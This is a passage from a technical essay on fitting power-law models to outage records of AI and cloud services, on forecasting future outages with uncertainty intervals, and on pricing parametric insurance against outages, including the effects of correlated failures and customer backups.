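| July | 44 | 36 |
| August | 22 | 22 |
| September | 9 | 40 |
| October (to about the 24th) | 6 | 37 |

With time measured from April 1, these counts give a β of 0.77 for Claude.ai and 1.08 for OpenAI. The Claude.ai value looks like clear improvement, but the curve fits badly, with a chi-squared statistic of 38 against a 5% critical value of 11.

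The power law fits worse when time is measured from the service's real start. Anthropic's incident reports go back to March 2023, so Claude.ai was at least three years old in April 2026. Because β must be positive, a power-law intensity cannot fall faster than 1/t. The expected monthly count could therefore have dropped by at most 12% between April and September, but the recorded count dropped by 75%. No power law that starts at launch can match that fall, whatever caused it. Starting the clock late makes the fall look possible because it treats an old service as new.

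### Operators' reports and users' reports

A status page lists the incidents its operator chose to publish. *Cloud Uptime Archive* compared a year of such reports from GitHub and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with failures users reported to the website Outage Report. Four of GitHub's five major incidents overlapped with user reports, as did two of AWS's four. Many minor incidents matched no user report. Across the archive, users reported failures more often than operators did, but the failures they reported were shorter. Most failures were of low severity in the operator reports and medium severity in the user reports.

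The choice of source could therefore change β if either kind of reporting became more complete over time. Suppose a service has 20 incidents a year, and its operator records half in the first year and all in the second. Counts of 10 and 20 give a β of ln(30/10)/ln 2, or 1.58.

Detection at AI services has had room to improve in this way. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents at its other cloud services. They point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. False alarms were also more common at the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

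User reports do not depend on the operator, but they grow with the number of users. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within hours of each other. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives US peaks of more than 35,000 reports for ChatGPT and roughly 1,400 for Claude on Downdetector, a site where users report problems. These figures reflect the size of each audience more than the seriousness of the outages. Downdetector's reports rose before the official entries appeared, but a delay of minutes or hours hardly changes β in a record of several years.

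Incident reports from either a provider or its users can stop. X, formerly Twitter, took down its status page after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. *Cloud Uptime Archive* used user reports to count 23 failures in the year before the sale and 13 in the year after. If the clock starts in October 2021, those totals give a β of 0.65. But the service was already about 15 years old by then, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 13 would occur about 13% of the time even at a constant failure rate.

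### Changing components and severity labels

Operators also change what their status pages cover. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had three Anthropic services to study: the API, the Claude chatbot and a developer console. Anthropic (2026) listed six components in August 2026, and by November 17 its page had ten lines, including one each for Claude on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms. OpenAI (2025) listed five services in mid-February 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed 12 components for its APIs, 12 for ChatGPT and one for its coding tool, Codex. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported an outage that affected 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex.

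When a status page adds components, its incident count rises even if no component becomes less reliable. Suppose a page covers three components in its first year, six in its second and ten in its third, and each has ten separate incidents a year. The yearly totals are 30, 60 and 100, which give a β of about 1.7.

Incidents that affect several components at once reduce this effect, but they can be counted in two ways. If the analyst counts each affected service separately, Chu and colleagues' 141 Anthropic reports become 242 incidents and OpenAI's 365 become 469. Counting each report as one incident avoids the clusters that these shared failures create.

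The entries vary widely in importance. Anthropic's page for November 3 to 17, 2026 shows nine incidents. One was a four-minute overload of two models. In another, a failure of Microsoft's service affected Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 for more than a day. Others concerned purchases, signing in with an Apple account on iPhones, and a test feature that lets Claude join video calls. A customer who uses only the API would have noticed few of the nine.

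Each operator has its own severity scale, so severity labels don't remove minor entries consistently across operators. In the reports that Chu and colleagues collected, Character.AI labeled 53% of its incidents critical, OpenAI 13% and Anthropic 4%. In late November 2026, Pulsetic's *Service comparison* listed 105 ChatGPT incidents over 90 days, 13 of them major, and 47 Claude incidents, 29 of them major.

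Even within one company's severity scale, an analyst has to choose which levels to count. Ranganathan and colleagues counted 129 incidents of severity 2 and 27 of severity 2.5, a label for equally serious incidents that engineers resolved during business hours. If the company had introduced the second label partway through a record, an analyst who counted only severity 2 would see a drop caused by the new label.

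Comparing operators by their number of reports is riskier still. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected 774 reports from AWS for 2016 to 2022 (about 110 per year), 127 from Microsoft's Azure for 2019 to 2024 (about 21 per year) and 2,186 from Google Cloud for 2016 to 2021 (about 360 per year). The companies publish different kinds of incident, so Google almost certainly did not fail 17 times as often as Azure.

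### Disruption days at AI services

According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the network-testing company Ookla analyzed US Downdetector reports for four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot) from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

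A power law that starts in January 2025 and passes through both totals has a β of just under 2. The earlier formula gives about the same β for steady reliability if use grows in proportion to time.

Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when its use was growing. If Ookla took the median over the whole period, those quiet months lowered Claude's threshold, so fairly ordinary days in 2026 could have exceeded it. ICT Business does not specify the period. The threshold does not fully explain the growth in reports, since Claude's reports nearly tripled from February to March 2026.

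ChatGPT's median daily reports, by contrast, fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while OpenAI reported rapid growth in use. Reports per user must have fallen even faster, which is reasonable evidence of improvement unless users became less inclined to report problems. A single β for "AI services" would average these opposite trends.

### Published availability in 2026

Operators also publish availability, the percentage of time a service worked over about the last 90 days. The figures for April 2026 come from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), those for September from Notebookcheck, and the rest from the operators' own pages.

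| Published | Claude.ai | Claude API | ChatGPT | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2025 | – | – | 99.31% | 99.55% |
| March 2026 | – | – | 99.91% | 99.99% |
| Late April 2026 | – | 99.05% | – | – |
| June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | – | – |
| August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | – | – |
| September 4, 2026 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.64% | 99.94% |

Claude.ai's downtime fell from about 25 hours in the 90 days ending June 10 to about 14 hours in the 90 days ending August 26. But the later period includes June and July, the two months with the most incidents in Pingoru's count. Downtime can fall while the number of incidents rises if the incidents are shorter or affect fewer users.

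Availability percentages can't be used to estimate β because they don't show how many outages occurred. An availability of 99.4% over 90 days could mean one 13-hour outage or 26 half-hour ones. The percentages also depend on how partial outages are weighted. According to Chu and colleagues, OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, so an hour counts as only 18 minutes of downtime. Pulsetic instead treats any time with an open incident as downtime, and its 90-day availability figures in late November were 73% for ChatGPT and 80% for Claude.

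Published figures can also change abruptly. In early March 2026, the *Surfing Complexity* post gave ChatGPT's availability as 98.86%, or about 25 hours of downtime in 90 days. Later that month, OpenAI's page showed 99.91%, or about two hours. A long outage may have dropped out of the reporting period, or OpenAI may have changed its calculation.

### The data that a sound fit needs

No one appears to have fitted a power law to the incident record of an AI service. Chu and colleagues analyzed the gaps between incidents but did not model a failure intensity that changes over time.

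Their results suggest that such a fit would be worth trying. At a constant Poisson rate, the mean gap between incidents is 1.44 times the median. At all eight services, the ratio was about two or more. For ChatGPT, the mean was 4.0 days and the median 2.0. A trend in the incident rate would raise the ratio, but so would clustered incidents.

A sound fit requires the start time of every incident, the service's launch date and the date complete recording began. It also requires daily or weekly use over the same period, in requests or compute hours. To apply one counting rule throughout, the analyst also needs to know when each component joined the status page, how the operator defined its severity labels, and which entries had a common cause. A second source, such as user reports, can reveal a change in the operator's reporting.

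Operators have most of this information but publish little of it. Microsoft's database, with hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, would come close to providing it, but Chen and colleagues published only normalized counts because of company policy.

ChatGPT's record in the data that Chu and colleagues released is probably the best public starting point. It contains 157 incidents and covers the period from about 2.5 months after launch to 21 months after launch, in August 2024. If β is near 1, estimating it with the likelihood for a late-starting record would give a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to distinguish a constant incident rate from a β of 1.5.

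The missing first two and a half months make up 12% of the calendar period, but would contain only 1.4% of the requests if monthly use grew in proportion to time. The researchers also plotted monthly visits to ChatGPT's website. These could serve as an approximate count of use, but they do not measure how much work each visitor asks for, which may have changed as the models improved.

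## Forecasting outages and pricing them from a fitted intensity

An operator who fits an intensity to a failure record usually wants to know how many failures will come next, and an insurer needs the same number to set a premium. Under the power law, the number of failures between time T and time T + h is a Poisson count with mean

m = Λ(T + h) − Λ(T) = λ[(T + h)^β − T^β].

If the record runs from 0 to T and contains n failures, maximum likelihood gives λ̂ = n/T^β̂, so the forecast becomes

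m̂ = n[(1 + h/T)^β̂ − 1].

NIST's prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours, which gives a β̂ of 0.537. The forecast for the next 500 hours is 10 × [(4/3)^0.537 − 1], or about 1.7 failures. The bias-corrected β of 0.484 lowers this to 1.5, while a constant failure rate would give 3.3.

### From β to a range of counts

The 95% interval for the prototype's β runs from 0.26 to 0.92. Putting both ends into the formula gives 0.8 to 3.0 expected failures in the next 500 hours. The range widens as the forecast gets longer:

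| Hours ahead | Forecast | With β = 0.26 | With β = 0.92 | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,500 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 13,500 | 24 | 8.1 | 73 | 90 |

These ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the expected total at hour 1,500. The estimate of ten comes from ten observed failures, so its standard error is about 32%. Uncertainty in β contributes a standard error of about 34% to the 500-hour forecast, and the two combine to about 47%. An approximate 95% interval for the expected number of failures in those 500 hours is therefore 0.7 to 4.2.

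The actual number of failures also varies around its expected value. This Poisson scatter is the largest source of variance in a short forecast, and for the 500-hour count it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total.

A Bayesian calculation can combine the three sources of uncertainty. With prior densities proportional to 1/β for β and to 1/Λ(T) for the expected total, the probability of no failure in the next h hours is

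[S / (S + n ln((T + h)/T))]^n,

where S is the sum of the ln(T/tᵢ), which is 18.61 for the prototype. The same method gives the probability of each other count.

| Failures in the next 500 hours | Power law, parameters taken as exact | Power law, parameters uncertain | Constant rate of one per 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% | 22% |
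| 4 or more | 9% | 12% | 43% |

A run without failures would be good evidence against the constant rate, but two failures would be weak evidence either way, since both models make that count fairly likely.

The formula also gives a range for the time of the next failure. IEC's *Power law model* (2013), an international standard, specifies such prediction intervals. For the prototype, the median wait after hour 1,500 is about 214 hours, and a 90% interval runs from 14 to 1,370 hours. Treating the parameters as exact would lower the upper end to about 940 hours.

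### Two ways to get the interval wrong

ReliaSoft's *Predicting the Number of Failures for Repairable Systems* warns that many engineers mistake bounds on the expected number of failures for bounds on the actual number. In its example, a system with a β̂ of 1.30 has run for 410 hours and is expected to fail 8.8 times in the next 200 hours. Poisson scatter alone gives a 90% range of 3 to 14 failures.

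To allow for uncertain parameters, ReliaSoft then replaces 8.8 with the upper bound on the expected number, 18.6, and reads both ends of the range from the resulting distribution, which gives 11 to 26 failures. The lower end is too high, because the range excludes eight failures, the most likely count under the fitted model. The lower limit should come from the lower bound on the expected number, about 4.2, which gives a very cautious range of 0 to 26. Treating the expected number as log-normal with the same bounds, and adding Poisson scatter, gives about 2 to 20.

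The opposite mistake is to plug the estimates into the Poisson formula and ignore their uncertainty. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) considers how many units of a fleet will fail in a coming period, and proves that plug-in intervals do not reach their nominal coverage even as the data grow without limit. The same is true of the power law if the forecast period grows in proportion to the record. For example, if β is 1 and the forecast covers a fifth year after four years of data, the variance from the estimated parameters is 56% of the Poisson variance, whether the record holds 40 failures or 4,000. With many failures, a nominal 95% plug-in interval would then contain the actual count only about 88% of the time.

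None of these intervals allows for a change in the trend. If the prototype's engineers stopped improving the design at hour 1,500 and the intensity stayed at its last value, the 500-hour forecast would rise only slightly, to 1.8. The risk of a wrong forecast is larger for a service whose trend can reverse. In the last two years of Yim's outage record, a simple moving average gave better forecasts than more elaborate methods.

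### Insurance that pays by the length of the outage

An insurer can turn a forecast of outages into a price once it knows what each outage will cost it. Ordinary insurance pays for the customer's assessed loss, while parametric insurance pays according to something anyone can observe, such as the wind speed of a hurricane or the length of an outage. With parametric insurance, the insurer saves the cost of assessing the damage and can pay quickly, but the payout may be higher or lower than the loss, a mismatch insurers call basis risk.

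*Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* considers a policy that pays a preset sum when a cloud outage exceeds a set duration. If outages follow a power-law process and each one independently has probability q of exceeding that duration, the payable outages are also a Poisson process, with intensity q·u(t). Over a period with m expected outages, a policy that pays y for each payable outage has an expected payout of qmy, and the premium adds a loading for the insurer's costs and risk. β therefore affects the premium through m, but the best choice of y depends only on the losses that payable outages cause.

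The paper's main result concerns that choice. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a customer gives to being underpaid, and 1 − w the weight for being overpaid. For a loss S, the insurer chooses y to minimize the average of

[w(S − y)]² when S exceeds y, and [(1 − w)(y − S)]² when it does not.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

w² × average shortfall = (1 − w)² × average overpayment,

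where both averages run over all payable outages, with zeros for outages that cause no shortfall or no overpayment. The y that satisfies it is called an expectile of the loss. With w = ½ it is the ordinary mean, and a larger w raises it.

For example, suppose a policy pays for outages longer than four hours, the time beyond four hours is exponentially distributed with a mean of nine hours, and the customer loses €1,000 per hour. The mean loss in a payable outage is €13,000. Paying that sum leaves the customer short in 37% of payable outages, and the payout differs from the loss by €6,600 on average. A customer with w = ⅔ should instead receive about €18,400. Shortfalls then occur in 20% of payable outages, but the average gap grows to about €9,100 and the expected payout, on which the premium depends, rises 42%. No preset sum removes the gap, because the policy pays the same amount for a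 five-hour outage as for a two-day one.

The insurer also has to know w. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*, derive it from the customer's attitude to risk. A larger payout helps the customer when an outage triggers it, but the customer pays the higher premium whether or not one does. The best w balances the two, and for a preset sum at most one such w exists. Because the premium depends on the probability of a payable event, and the best w depends on the premium, an error in the forecast would now distort the payout as well.

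Their method assumes at most one incident during the cover period, which suits the hurricanes in their simulation but is a poor fit for a service with 4.25 expected outages a year. If every outage were payable, only about 7% of years would have one or none. To keep the chance of two or more payable outages below 5%, the policy would have to pay for fewer than about one outage in twelve.

### What the simulation tested

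The insurance paper runs 10,000 simulations of 500 policyholders over five years. Outages at three services follow a power law, with β of 1.6, 1 and 0.62 in Crow's notation. Outage lengths follow log-normal and gamma distributions, and the customer's loss is a linear function of outage length.

Most of its results on the gap between payouts and losses are for the first year. All three services have 4.25 expected outages that year by construction, so the results mainly test the payout formula and the model of durations and give little information about the effect of a trend. They should hold reasonably well for a service with a different β if its outages have similar lengths.

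Outage durations strongly affect the price over five years, because outages lengthen and a growing share of them exceeds any given trigger. If durations were exponentially distributed, with the paper's means of about 9 hours in the first year and 19 in the fifth, an eight-hour trigger would make 41% of outages payable in the first year and 66% in the fifth. The expected number of payable outages would rise by 60% at the steady service. At the improving service it would fall by 44%, compared with a 65% fall in the expected number of all outages.

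Running a simulation 10,000 times removes nearly all of the random error in its averages. For the deteriorating service, the standard error of the average number of fifth-year outages would be about 0.04. The repeated runs don't reduce any error in β, because β is an input to the simulation.

### Differences in level that became differences in trend

The three values of β depend on the doubtful four-year totals of 39 outages at Heroku, 17 at Amazon and 10 at Microsoft, and on the assumption that each service had the same number of outages in its first year. That number is 4.25, a quarter of Amazon's total, which makes Amazon's outage rate constant (β = 1). Solving 4.25 × 4^β = 39 gives β = 1.6 for Heroku, and solving 4.25 × 4^β = 10 gives β = 0.62 for Microsoft.

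The assumption turns a service that failed more often into one that was getting worse, and a service that failed less often into one that was getting better. Any other common starting value would fit the totals just as exactly. The forecasts for the fifth year depend heavily on which value the analyst picks:

| Assumption | Heroku | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 expected outages in year one at every service | 16.8 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
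| 2.5 in year one at every service | 21.7 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 9.75 in year one at every service | 9.75 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| A constant rate at each service | 9.75 | 4.25 | 2.5 |

If the constant rates are right, a premium based on the paper's shapes would be 56% too low for Heroku's customers and 70% too high for Microsoft's in the first year. In the fifth year, it would be 72% too high for Heroku's and 40% too low for Microsoft's. A single premium for all five years would have smaller errors, 14% too high for Heroku's and 8% too low for Microsoft's, because the shapes give the right total for the first four years.

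Even the outage dates would resolve only part of this. If Heroku's 39 dates gave a β̂ of 1.6, the 95% interval would be 1.14 to 2.14, which excludes a constant rate. If Microsoft's ten dates gave a β̂ of 0.62, the interval would be 0.30 to 1.06, so an insurer could not rule out a constant rate even with the full record. The simulation doesn't need the true shapes to illustrate the payout formula, but nobody should use its assumed shapes to price cover for the three companies.

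### Services that fail together

The simulation also assumes that the services fail independently. This doesn't affect the expected total payout, since expected payouts add even when failures are related, but it has a large effect on how much the total varies, and so on the capital an insurer must hold.

Suppose 500 customers each have a 10% chance of one payable outage in a year. The insurer expects 50 claims whether or not the outages are correlated. If outages were independent across customers, the standard deviation would be about 7 claims. If all 500 customers relied on one provider, there would be either no claims or 500, with a standard deviation of 150. Splitting the customers equally between two independent providers reduces the standard deviation to 106, but if the two providers' outages have a correlation of 0.4, it is about 125.

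Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model such dependence for a synthetic portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms and five cloud providers. In ordinary years, a firm's chance of a loss from an interruption ranges from 22% to 81% depending on the provider. Any two providers are more likely to both cause a loss in the same year than they would be if they were independent. For the providers with chances of 36% and 22%, the joint chance is 16% in the model and would be 8% under independence, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. For the two least reliable providers, it is 58% in the model and would be 57% under independence.

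Lopez and Nkameni chose plausible values for these figures, guided by a 2018 report from the insurance market Lloyd's, rather than estimating them from outage records, because public data on cloud outages are scarce. Shared software, login systems and network suppliers make some positive dependence likely, but its size is a guess.

A fitted power law could supply the individual probabilities. If a service has m expected outages next year and each affects a given customer with probability r, the customer's chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−mr). With 4.25 outages and r = 0.105, this gives the 36% in the example. But fitting each service separately does not show whether two of them fail together. An insurer would need the outage dates for both, and few pairs of services have had enough major outages for a precise estimate.

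The model treats ordinary years separately from a stressed regime, in which a provider fails for all its users at once. Lopez and Nkameni consider the probability of such a failure impossible to evaluate accurately, so they assume that it happens and calculate how much the insurer would lose. A power law fitted to frequent, mostly small incidents would not supply that probability, because it has no term for how many customers each incident affects.

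The two regimes can give an insurer opposing incentives. If premiums are proportional to expected losses, unreliable providers bring in the most premium income, and the provider with the 81% annual chance of an interruption takes the largest share of the portfolio in most of the model's solutions. That share also exposes the insurer to large losses if the provider suffers a general outage. An insurer who overestimated a provider's β would overstate its future claims, and could then concentrate its portfolio on that provider for income that depends on customers accepting an inflated premium.

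### What an outage costs the customer

Even with the right number of outages, a loss that simply grows in proportion to their length misses several things. In the model of Lopez and Nkameni, a customer loses a fixed amount a per day until a backup plan starts. After that the daily loss falls to a fraction b of a. Once the provider restores the service, the loss declines steadily to zero over a recovery period of V days. For an outage of T days and a backup that starts after U days, with U less than T, the total is

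a[U + b(T − U)] + abV/2.

Without a working backup it is a(T + V/2).

If a firm loses €2,700 a day and needs two days to recover, a two-day outage without a backup costs it €8,100. A backup that starts after one day and leaves 40% of the daily loss reduces the cost to €4,860. A four-hour outage without a backup still costs €3,150, of which €2,700 comes from the recovery period. The two-day outage is twelve times as long but costs only 2.6 times as much, and a policy that pays only after, say, eight hours would not cover the four-hour outage.

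In the synthetic portfolio, outages and recoveries each last two days on average, and 20% of firms have no usable backup plan. With exponential durations, firms whose backup started in time lost €5,310 on average, and the others lost €6,220. The first group lost less even though their outages lasted twice as long (2.8 days compared with 1.4). Their outages were longer because a backup starts in time only if the outage is long enough.

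In this model, the shape of the duration distribution affects the average loss less than the backup does. The average loss rose from €5,770 to €6,180 when many very short and a few very long outages were replaced with outages of more similar length, keeping the mean at two days. Very short outages cause little loss before the backup starts, and long ones cause less once it is running.

A backup can also fail with the service it is meant to replace. When fire destroyed a data center of the French provider OVHcloud in 2021, some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building. Such customers face the full daily cost for the whole outage, but a parametric policy with one preset sum pays them the same as customers whose backups were elsewhere.
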